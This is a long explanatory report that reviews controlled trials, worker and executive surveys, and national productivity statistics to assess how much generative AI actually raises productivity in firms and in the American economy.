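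For several weeks before introducing AI, the firm records how long bids take and how often they need correcting. Comparing later bids with this baseline isn't enough, because bids may happen to get easier at the same time as AI arrives. Staff should therefore describe each new bid and estimate its difficulty before a random draw decides whether they may use AI on it.

The firm should also list any bids that staff keep out of the draw, because withheld tasks spoiled METR's second trial. METR has suggested shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone the same task. Another option is to assign each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI, which stops staff from choosing which tasks to enter. But that takes more participants, and those who rely on AI most may refuse to join. Whichever design it uses, a small firm may be able to detect only large effects. METR's first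 trial covered 246 tasks, and halving the width of its confidence interval would take about four times as many.

The hours must include writing prompts, waiting, checking and rework, even when somebody else does the rework. If staff do other jobs while an AI agent runs, they should record the hours they worked on the bid separately from the total time it took from start to finish. Invented figures for an average bid show why this matters.

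| Hours per bid | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the draft, including prompts and waiting | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Checking by the author | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Corrections by a colleague | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Fixing errors found later | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Total | 8.5 | 8.0 |

The writer can truthfully say that AI cut drafting time by a third, while the firm saves only 6 percent. If the firm asked staff to estimate the savings before showing them the results, it would learn how far off their estimates were and how much to trust such estimates next time.

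Someone who doesn't know which bids involved AI should grade them, with names removed and the AI and non-AI bids mixed together. Graders may still recognise AI's style, so it helps to ask them to guess which bids involved AI and check how often they are right.

Some drawbacks of using AI take months to appear. Burelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which people with unrestricted AI built software as productively as people who used it with more structured guidance. When both groups later had to maintain software without AI, 77 percent of the unrestricted group failed, compared with 39 percent of the guided group. After six months, the construction firm should count the errors that clients found in its bids and ask the people who wrote the bids to revise a few without AI.

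## Controlled trials in other kinds of work

A trial of AI outside programming is only as reliable as its way of judging the results, because researchers can't test work such as a consultant's report by running it, as they can with a program.

### Consultants, office workers and designers

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of 13 AI models or none. They did tasks from their own profession, such as revising a financial report or evaluating suppliers' contracts, and took about 26 minutes per task on average. Work that scored at least 2 out of 7 earned $15, and work that scored 5 or more earned another $15.

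People with AI earned 81 percent more per minute in basic pay and 146 percent more in total with bonuses. Their average grade rose from 3.3 to 3.9.

Average pay per minute can rise by a much larger percentage than total working time falls. Suppose two people take 10 and 30 minutes over a $15 task, so they earn $1.50 and $0.50 a minute, an average of $1. AI then lets the faster one finish in 5 minutes and doesn't help the other. The average rises by 75 percent, to $1.75. That is the right figure if they repeat the task all day, but if each does it only once, together they save 5 minutes out of 40, or 12.5 percent.

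The gain also depended on the task. AI added $1.58 a minute, bonuses included, when the work was mainly analysis and writing. When people had to complete several steps in other software, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gain was $0.34 a minute and could have been due to chance. Merali's participants used plain chatbots with little access to tools, so the $0.34 gain probably understates what the AI agents of late 2026 can do.

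In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a shorter task. Participants got an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business such as a cafeteria. They had to study a brief report, then reply with a diagnosis and a solution. About half, chosen at random, had an assistant that ran on GPT-4.1.

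AI raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and by 0.83 among people with more. If scores follow a bell curve, the larger gain lifts an average person above about 89 percent of similar people working without AI. Most of the benefit was better answers, since AI saved only 1 to 1.5 minutes on work that took people without it just over ten. About 13 percent of the people who weren't supposed to use AI probably did, so the true gains may be larger.

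The third recent trial, *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026), comes from the design software company Figma. It tested the company's AI tool on 50 product designers and 50 product managers. Participants had to change the screens of a social media app to match a picture, which meant switching the app to dark mode, adding a menu item and creating a comment panel that opened with a click. Those who finished were about 20 percent faster with AI.

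The product managers gained most, saving about 23 minutes over the three tasks. For the designers, one statistical model gives a saving of 7.5 minutes and another gives 3 minutes, and the smaller saving could be due to chance. These comparisons leave out people who didn't finish. AI raised the share of product managers who completed the comment panel by 38 percentage points, so the times with AI probably include slower people who would not have finished without it. If so, the trial understates the time AI saved.

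### Whether the graders could have been fooled

If polish sways graders, a trial can show a gain even when AI output only seems better, which is the problem critics allege. The three trials differ in how well they guard against this.

| Trial | Who judged the work | Whether they knew who had AI | Time counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merali | Experts in the same field | Not stated in the main text | Until the participant finished |
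| Cruces and colleagues | An AI model, with two students regrading a tenth | The students did not | Until the participant finished |
| Stewart and colleagues | The people running the sessions | Almost certainly | Until the judge approved the design |

An OpenAI model graded answers that another OpenAI model had helped to write, so it might have favoured a familiar style. But its grades agreed closely with those of the two students. People with AI were also much more likely to identify the cause of the business problem, which takes more than good style. In the design trial, the judges probably knew who had AI, but they were comparing each design with a picture, which left little room for taste. Figma sells the tool and had an interest in the result.

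Graders who don't know who used AI can still be swayed by its prose, though experts should be harder to impress. In Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, professors wrote 40 questions that contract law students might ask, answered them, and graded answers without knowing which came from AI. The AI systems did about as well as the best professor. The graders marked 3.5 percent of AI answers and 12 percent of their colleagues' answers as harmful to students' learning. The study tested AI working alone, but its results make it less likely that only careless or inexpert readers approve of AI's work.

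The bigger weakness is that nobody acted on the work. A consultant in Merali's trial who got a figure badly wrong could lose at most $30, and no client made a decision based on it. The recorded times include any checking that participants chose to do, but not the hours a colleague might later have spent correcting the work. In the design trial, the recorded time ran until somebody else accepted the result, which is closer to how an office works.

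### When people do worse than the AI alone

Merali's experts also graded the models' own answers to the analytical tasks. People without AI averaged 3.5 out of 7. People with AI averaged about 4.3 whether their model was weak or strong, although the best models scored about 6 on their own. People improved the weak models' drafts but made the strong models' drafts worse. Merali thinks people brought the work closer to their own standard, although the graders may have preferred AI's style and marked down answers that people had rewritten.

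Many other experiments show the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that also covered AI working alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

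An example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose AI gets 90 of 100 questions right and a person gets 60. The person overrules AI on 20 questions but can't tell which of its answers are wrong, so 18 of the 20 discarded answers were right. The person gets 12 of the 20 right. The final score is

72 + 12 = 84,

which is much better than the person alone and worse than AI alone. If the 20 had included all ten of AI's mistakes, the score would have been 80 + 12 = 92, better than either.

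Here people lose value by trusting AI too little, whereas the critics worry that users trust it too much. Both errors come from failing to tell good output from bad. In a trial at Minnesota Law School with a similar result, about 100 students used AI to revise legal memos. Weak drafts often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*.

Skill in using AI may therefore matter a great deal. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had 179 students, mostly engineers, spend three days learning how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except a language model. The ChatGPT group scored 56 percent on the final exam and the others 48 percent. The exam was multiple choice, so persuasive writing could not raise the scores. Students with more of what the researchers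 call "AI interaction competence" gained more, while university grades made no clear difference.

This competence covers writing and refining prompts as well as filtering and checking answers, so the result can't be credited to checking alone. Anand and Idan are also inconsistent about how they measured it. They list it among the skills students rated themselves on, but later write that they inferred it from behaviour. Twenty students without ChatGPT and nine with it dropped out, which could have distorted the comparison of exam scores in either direction.

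Better tools may also reduce the need for this skill. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave 206 law students legal complaints to work through. When AI highlighted passages, students finished 30 percent faster with no loss of quality, but AI summaries made no difference. Highlights may have helped more because they direct readers to the original words, whereas a careful reader has to check a summary against the whole document.

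### The first trials, and what came later

The best-known results are older. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, gave writing tasks to 453 professionals. ChatGPT cut their time by 40 percent and raised the quality of their work by 18 percent.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant at different times. With it, the agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and novices and less skilled agents resolved at least 30 percent more, as Cruces and colleagues report. The company didn't randomly choose who got the assistant first, so the study is weaker evidence of cause than a controlled trial. But the agents served real customers, and the hourly figures already include any time they spent checking the AI's suggestions.

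*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing a new product, consultants with AI completed 12 percent more tasks and worked 25 percent faster. The researchers also chose one business problem that they expected GPT-4 to get wrong. Without AI, 84.5 percent of consultants solved it. In the two groups with AI, 60 and 71 percent solved it, according to Business Data Solutions' *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026).

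This is good evidence that skilled people will follow bad advice in their own field. It doesn't show how often AI gives bad advice, because the researchers chose a problem meant to make the model fail. The consultants also couldn't easily tell which kind of task they had, since the two kinds looked about equally hard.

Later models can do more. Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, found that GPT-4 helped law students with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays. In the 2026 Minnesota trial, students with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did 50 to 70 percent better at drawing together legal materials and finished sooner. The tasks were different, so the two results don't measure progress exactly. Merali compared models on the same set of tasks and found that people finished about 8 percent faster for each year newer their model was. But the quality of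 their work didn't rise with the size of the model, so people seem to have gained little besides speed from better AI.

### What people can do once AI is gone

A good report written with AI may be weak evidence of what its author knows. Straight after the email task, Cruces and colleagues asked everyone, now without the assistant, to explain the cause of the business problem again and answer two multiple-choice questions. Among less educated people, those who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, about a seventh of their gain on the email. The researchers don't call this lasting skill, because participants could have scored higher just by remembering the AI's diagnosis.

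The follow-up, which people did without AI, also showed a difference among those who had asked AI for a lot of help. The ones who had spent little time on the original task did about 0.67 standard deviations worse than the others, although their emails had been just as good. The emails were as good as they looked, but a boss who saw only them would have wrongly thought that both groups understood the problem.

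In an Anthropic experiment, programmers who could use AI learned less than those who could not. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, this group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to Anthropic. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

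The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. This matters for the critics' claim because programmers who can't find errors will approve more bad code. If people learn their trade this way, the false approval rate could rise even if AI's output doesn't get more deceptive.

Quiz scores seem to have depended on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted participants into six styles. Average scores were 65 to 86 percent for three of the styles, which included asking for explanations or asking only about concepts, and 24 to 39 percent for the other three. These groups were small, and people chose their own style, so the more curious programmers might have learned more whichever style they used.

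*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite overall result. In the experiment, 211 students had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it that day, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Those who had AI write for them submitted better essays at first but had lost that advantage after a week. Students who had used AI estimated its effect on their scores fairly accurately, while those who hadn't used it overestimated how much it would have helped. So people don't always misjudge AI's help, though a test score may be easier to judge than time saved.

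| Study | When people worked without AI | Effect of earlier AI use, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes | Same day | +0.28 |
| Contractor and Reyes | One week later | +0.21 |
| Cruces and colleagues, less education | Straight afterwards | +0.17 |
| Cruces and colleagues, more education | Straight afterwards | +0.07, could be chance |
| Shen and Tamkin | Straight afterwards | −0.74 |

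The instructions may explain some of the disagreement. Shen and Tamkin told people to finish as fast as they could, whereas Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same amount of time, and students with AI spent a larger share of it reading and searching. The trials also covered different subjects. Students can learn facts about gene editing by reading a clear explanation, but programmers may need to make and fix mistakes, which Shen and Tamkin think is why the group without AI learned more.

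Other studies also found mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 people in which AI improved immediate performance but lowered later performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations. The drop occurred mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Contractor and Reyes report that practice with an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not junior ones. An employer who judges trainees by their work with AI could therefore badly overestimate what they can do without it, especially if they mostly ask it for finished answers.

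### Why short tasks often show larger gains than whole jobs

Researchers usually choose tasks that AI can attempt, supply all the information needed and stop the clock when the participant finishes. A job also includes meetings, finding out what the client really wants, and waiting for other people. If tasks that suit AI take up a share s of someone's hours, and AI cuts the time they take by a fraction c, the saving over the whole job is

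s × c.

If a recruiter spends 8 hours of a 40-hour week writing, the 40 percent time saving in Noy and Zhang's trial would free up 3.2 hours, or 8 percent of the week.

Survey answers fit this pattern. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that people reported an average time saving of only 1.9 percent across 156 work activities. The largest saving, for problem-solving and data analysis, was 11.8 percent. These self-reported estimates could be wrong, but they are far below the gains in most short trials. Raising the income of a whole business is even harder. Cruces and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI advice had no significant average effect on the revenues or profits of Kenyan entrepreneurs.

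But a task can also be too short for AI to help, as Yu and colleagues found with their easier tasks. If writing prompts, waiting and checking take a minutes and AI cuts the rest of a T-minute task by a fraction c, the net saving is

cT − a.

With c = 0.5 and a = 5, AI adds a minute to an 8-minute task but saves 7 minutes on a 24-minute one. Figma's professional designers had similar results. AI made no clear difference to their two shorter tasks, which took about 8 minutes each, but saved nearly 8 minutes on the comment panel, which took about 24. The comment panel was also a different kind of work, so its length may not be the only reason AI saved time on it.

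Some jobs consist largely of short tasks that suit AI. A customer support agent answers one question after another, many of them similar, so an agent who answers faster can serve more customers. That is probably why Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found a 15 percent gain in ordinary work. Someone who spends most of the week in meetings might save hardly any time with the same assistant.

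## From faster tasks to company profits and national productivity

When AI saves a salaried employee an hour, the employer's costs stay the same. The employer gains only if the employee does something useful with the hour, or if the company can eventually manage with fewer employees.

### Where a saved hour goes

Suppose AI saves an insurance claims handler an hour a day. The handler could settle more claims, or study each one more closely and catch more fraud. But the handler may spend part of the hour checking the AI's work or taking a longer lunch. And if a manager has to sign off every large payment, the extra claims may have to wait for approval.

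In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked Danish workers how they used the time chatbots saved them. About 85 percent of users spent it on other tasks, 30 percent spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks or leisure. By their own account, workers seldom waste the saved time, but the study doesn't show how much the other tasks were worth.

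Some of those tasks exist only because of AI. Of the new AI-related tasks that workers described, about 35 percent involved checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and about 26 percent involved fitting AI into the workplace. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, one in ten had more work because of the technology, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of it.

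Most projects also include steps that AI doesn't speed up. Suppose a software project takes 100 days, of which coding accounts for 30. If AI halves the coding time, the project takes 85 days, so it is only 15 percent shorter. More generally, if a step takes up a share s of a project and AI makes that step k times as fast, the project takes

1 − s + s/k

of its former time. If AI made coding ten times as fast, the project would take 73 days, and if coding took no time at all, it would still take 70. A programmer whose AI tool improved from doubling coding speed to multiplying it by ten would be amazed, but the client would get the software only 12 days sooner. Bigger savings require AI to speed up the design, testing and meetings as well.

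A slow step can also create a queue. Suppose a team writes 10 code changes a week, and its reviewers have time for 12. With AI, the programmers write 15, but the company can release only 12, so the queue grows by three changes every week. The programmers can truthfully report a 50 percent gain, while the company releases only 20 percent more than before. Similarly, Chen and Stratton found that slower code review held back the output of coding agents. The bottleneck may not last, because the company could hire more reviewers or use AI for some of the reviewing.

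AI could raise national productivity without making the companies that use it much more profitable. If every insurer can process claims more cheaply, competition may force them all to cut their premiums, and customers would get most of the benefit.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations where they expected chatbots to have the earliest and strongest effects, including software development, teaching and accounting. They received about 25,000 responses in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and linked them to official monthly records of pay and hours.

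Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) reported in an earlier version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* that users saved an average of 2.8 percent of their working hours, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. The figure ranged from 0.6 percent for teachers whose schools didn't encourage AI use to 6.8 percent for marketing professionals whose employers did.

Controlled trials in some of the same occupations found gains of 15 percent or more. Part of the difference comes from how often people use AI. A typical user in Denmark used a chatbot only every third or fourth day, and spent 5 to 6 percent of working hours on it on those days. The trials had also concentrated on the jobs that suit AI best, such as customer support. Teachers, accountants and financial advisers reported savings about half as large as workers in those jobs did.

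These answers fit poorly with the idea that users greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. The technical workers in METR's survey reported a median speedup of 3x, but ordinary Danish office workers thought they were saving only a few minutes a day. The Danish workers may still have overestimated, in which case their true time saving was below 2.8 percent.

To estimate the effect on pay, the researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares changes in pay between two groups. Suppose that after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, pay rose by 9.0 percent for chatbot users and 8.8 percent for similar non-users. The estimated effect would be 0.2 percentage points, even if users already earned more before the release. The method assumes that without chatbots both groups' pay would have grown at the same rate, so the researchers checked whether their pay trends differed before the release.

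The study found no effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours by December 2024, and could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. This held even for people who used chatbots every day or reported large gains. Total employment and wage bills changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged AI use than at other workplaces.

This is much weaker evidence about productivity than it may seem. In the 2025 version, the researchers estimated that only 3 to 7 percent of workers' productivity gains reached their pay. If the share is 5 percent, a worker who becomes 2.8 percent more productive is paid 0.14 percent more, which is far too little to detect. Recorded hours needn't fall either, since most users filled the saved time with other work. Employers may have kept nearly all of the benefit, but the researchers couldn't check whether revenue had risen because the company accounts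 available to them ended in 2022. The pay records also end before the coding agents of 2025 and 2026 came into wide use.

### What executives report

Executives can see more of a company's results than its employees can. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, 89 percent of executives said it had not affected labour productivity at their firm over the past three years. The average reported gain was 0.29 percent, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

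If executives had simply believed their most enthusiastic employees, they would have reported much larger gains. But they could have missed small gains. A company whose sales rise or fall by 10 percent in a normal year will struggle to notice that AI added 1 percent.

They were more hopeful about the future, expecting AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, nearly five times the gain they reported for the previous three. American executives expected 2.3 percent, while American employees in a separate survey expected only 0.9 percent. This somewhat supports the complaint that bosses expect more from AI than the people who have to use it. But even 2.3 percent over three years is less than 1 percent a year, which would disappoint an investor who needed AI to transform the economy.

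American finance chiefs seem to perceive larger productivity gains from AI than their own answers about revenue and employment imply. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked nearly 750 executives how much AI had raised labour productivity in 2025, and the average answer was 1.8 percent. They also asked how AI had changed revenue and employment, which together give the change in revenue per employee. For example, if AI raises revenue by 0.5 percent and cuts employment by 0.1 percent, revenue per employee rises by about 0.6 percent. The gain calculated this way was about 0.8 percent in high-skill services such as finance, and about 0.4 percent in low-skill services, manufacturing and construction.

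Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably exists because revenue takes time to respond and doesn't yet reflect improvements in quality. A firm that answers its customers faster this year may not win more business until next year. The executives may also have overestimated the gain. The data can't separate these explanations, and both the perceived and implied figures depend on executives' judgement of what AI caused.

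The 1.8 percent is also about six times the average that Yotzov and colleagues found at almost the same time, although their figure covers three years rather than one. The two surveys asked different questions of different firms, so neither measures AI's effect precisely, but both are compatible with small gains so far.

Companies may give investors a rosier account. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls, where executives present results to investors and analysts. Executives may exaggerate on these calls in the hope of raising the share price, but they have little reason to do so in a confidential survey.

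### The claim that 95 percent of AI projects fail

In July 2025 MIT NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab, published a much gloomier result. *The GenAI Divide* (2025) stated that 95 percent of organisations were getting no return on the $30–40 billion businesses had spent on generative AI. Critics often cite this figure as proof that the technology doesn't work.

The report is unclear about whether the 95 percent refers to organisations or to pilots, which are small trial projects. The headline figure is a share of organisations, but a passage quoted in Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) says that 5 percent of pilots are "extracting millions in value" and that most of the others have "no measurable P&L [profit and loss] impact". These are different claims, because one organisation can run many pilots. A pilot that saved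 $200,000 would also fall outside the 5 percent, and one whose savings nobody measured would fit the description of having no measurable impact.

Rossman Partners' *State of AI Report by MIT* lists other figures from the report. Sixty percent of organisations had evaluated an AI system built for large organisations, 20 percent had run a pilot and 5 percent had put one into regular use. If the headline 95 percent comes from that last figure, most of that group never ran a pilot, and a quarter of the organisations that did (5/20) went on to regular use. About 40 percent had deployed general tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot.

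The sample is another weakness. According to PPC Land, the researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly announced projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. People who attend conferences about a technology aren't a random sample of managers. Five percent of 52 organisations is fewer than three, so one more success or failure would have changed the result considerably.

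Even if the 95 percent figure were right, it would do little to support the critics' first claim. The report attributed most failures to systems that didn't remember feedback or fit into the way people worked. Employees notice such faults quickly, and a company that abandons a pilot has found them in time. The better surveys of executives also found small effects, so the MIT report may be roughly right that few companies had yet earned much from AI, but it can't establish that 95 percent earned nothing.

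### Acemoglu's formula

The economist Daron Acemoglu has estimated what AI could do for a whole economy. He measures the gain in total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which implies that making part of an economy more efficient matters in proportion to the size of that part:

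gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Suppose producing everything in a small economy costs $1,000, and $46 of that pays for tasks AI can help with. If AI cuts the cost of those tasks by 14 percent, it saves about $6.40, or 0.64 percent of the total.

In an essay for Fortune (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI would meaningfully affect about 4.6 percent of tasks in the American economy within a decade, and that businesses using generative AI gained about 14 percent on average. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.64 percent over ten years; his own figure is 0.66 percent because of rounding. That is under 0.07 percent a year, too little to show up in national statistics.

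Both inputs now look low. They predate the coding agents and long autonomous tasks of 2026, and the answer is very sensitive to them.

| Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | Gain in total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14% | 0.6% |
| 4.6% | 40% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 14% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 40% | 8.0% |
| 40% | 40% | 16.0% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. A 40 percent cut in cost is harder to achieve than a 40 percent cut in time, because wages are only part of the cost. If wages make up 60 percent of a task's cost, cutting the hours by 40 percent lowers the total by 24 percent, before the company pays for the AI. Baslandze and colleagues cite work by Aghion and Bunel, who used a similar framework and estimated productivity gains of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, or 0.7 to 13 percent over ten years.

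Surveys offer a rough check on Acemoglu's figure. In November 2025, 41 percent of American workers used generative AI at work, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, a reprint from The Economist. In an earlier American survey that Humlum and Vestergaard cite, users said it saved them 5.4 percent of their hours. Multiplying the two gives a saving of 2.2 percent of all working hours. If wages are again 60 percent of costs, that lowers total costs by about 1.3 percent, twice Acemoglu's estimate for a whole decade. But this relies on users' own estimates and assumes they put every saved hour to equally good use. If they overestimated as badly as the programmers in METR's first trial, the real saving could be zero.

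The formula also covers only cheaper ways of doing existing work. It leaves out the benefit of new products, such as a drug that a laboratory would not have discovered without AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board think AI already appears to be speeding up research and development (*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026). Faster research could eventually matter more than all the time saved on emails and reports.

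### The productivity J-curve

Some economists think the small gains so far are to be expected this early. Before a company can benefit much from a new technology, it has to retrain people, redesign its procedures and try things that fail. As a result, measured productivity falls or stagnates before it rises, which looks like a letter J on a graph.

Suppose a company has 100 employees, who each bring in $100,000 of sales a year. In the first year, ten of them stop their normal work to reorganise the company around AI. The reorganisation later makes everyone 15 percent more productive.

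| | Before AI | During the reorganisation | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees serving customers | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Employees reorganising | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Sales | $10.0 million | $9.0 million | $11.5 million |
| Sales per employee | $100,000 | $90,000 | $115,000 |

In the middle column, productivity seems to have fallen by 10 percent because the figure leaves out what the ten employees produced, which was better procedures and better-trained colleagues. Statisticians would count a new machine as investment, but they mostly miss this kind of work. The statistics later overstate productivity, because the company benefits from an investment that statisticians never recorded.

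In a speech the Federal Reserve (2026) published in February, the speaker compared AI to electricity and argued that companies may need costly experiments before they get the full benefit. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor, but much more once their owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

Humlum and Vestergaard think their Danish results look like the bottom of a J-curve, since employers were paying for training and integration without any visible effect on earnings or hours. The new tasks they recorded only partly support this. Writing an AI policy or connecting a chatbot to a company's files is an investment, because the company does it once and benefits for years. Checking AI output, which made up a substantial part of the new work, is an expense that recurs for as long as the output needs checking.

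The J-curve can be used to excuse almost any disappointing result, because a technology that will raise productivity in five years can look the same today as one that never will. The theory becomes testable once someone predicts when productivity should start to rise. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a claim that the American economy had already entered the "harvest phase", and newer productivity data allow a first check of that claim.

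### What American productivity data show

American output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The rise during the quarter itself was about 0.9 percent, which would amount to 3.6 percent if it continued for a year. Quarterly figures vary a lot. Over the year to that quarter, growth was 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

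The longer-term productivity trend is better than it was before the AI boom. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026), an analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compares three periods.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | Growth in total factor productivity, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% |

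Output per hour can rise without better technology. A restaurant that serves twice as many customers on a busy night with the same staff and kitchen has higher output per hour, although nobody has learned to cook faster. Economists call this higher utilisation. Companies can also buy more equipment for each worker, or employ more experienced people. Subtracting these contributions leaves total factor productivity:

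growth in output per hour = equipment and utilisation + workforce skills + total factor productivity

Li's figures for the period since 2023 give 2.5 = 1.3 + 0.5 + 0.7. More than half of the growth came from equipment and utilisation, which contributed nearly twice as much as in 2005–2022. Annual total factor productivity growth, which should reflect better technology, rose by only 0.2 percentage points. If AI caused all of that increase, its effect would be about three times Acemoglu's annual figure, but a change that small could easily have other causes.

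The newest figures are worse. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives quarterly estimates for American business, again as annual rates.

| Quarter | Output per hour | Change in utilisation | Total factor productivity, adjusted for utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, third | 4.55% | 1.16% | 2.35% |
| 2025, fourth | 2.33% | 0.72% | 0.30% |
| 2026, first | 0.08% | 2.32% | −2.13% |
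| 2026, second | 1.20% | 1.85% | −2.19% |

Over these four quarters, adjusted total factor productivity fell by 0.42 percent. This surely doesn't mean that American technology got worse in early 2026. Economists can only estimate how hard people and machines are working, and any error in that estimate directly affects the adjusted figure. The calculation also assumes that new equipment earns a normal return, so if companies have built data centres that they don't yet fully use, measured total factor productivity will be lower, as the J-curve would predict. The series therefore doesn't show that AI is useless, but anyone who claims that an AI productivity boom has arrived has to account for this decline.

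The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) used a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy had entered a long period of fast growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the estimate was 57 percent based on output per hour and 21 percent based on total factor productivity. With data only up to 1997, the model produced similarly mixed signals, although the computer boom had already begun. A real boom can therefore look doubtful in its early years, but the same mixed signals could also appear when no boom follows.

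If AI were behind the faster growth, the industries that use it most should have improved most. Li finds that of the four industries with the highest AI adoption (professional services, information, finance and education), only professional services added more to national productivity growth than it used to, relative to other industries. But FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that output per hour in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared. Both can be right, because Li measures each industry's contribution to the national total, which also depends on the industry's size.

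The information sector is an awkward test case because it includes companies that produce AI software. Carollo and colleagues report that AI developers now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Some of the sector's gain may therefore come from selling AI rather than using it, and that part of the gain would not show whether customers benefit as well.

The national figures may also have other explanations. The Nightly notes that tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from relatively low-productivity sectors such as farming and construction, which raises average productivity even if nobody becomes more productive. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far, and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. They think AI will probably have large and lasting effects eventually.

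### AI companies' own research

AI companies should be among the first to benefit, since their staff know the tools well and much of their work is programming. But Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) says that in October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. An internal index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work. When one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, the company credited more computing power and organisational investment.

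This resembles the software project in which faster coding saves only a few days, because researchers still have to choose experiments, wait for computing power and interpret the results. Consistent with this, Anthropic judged in April that AI had not come close to doubling the company's rate of progress, even though its staff were merging many times more code.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, gave a different impression the following month. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

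The two statements may not conflict. Progress in AI could be getting harder and would have slowed without AI's help, in which case a steady rate would hide a large contribution. AI may also have started to help more between the two statements. The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements and went against the company's interest in making its models look powerful. But it can't show how fast Google DeepMind would have progressed without AI, and programmers in METR's trials had to guess the same thing about their own work.

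## Whether customers' spending shows that the benefit is real

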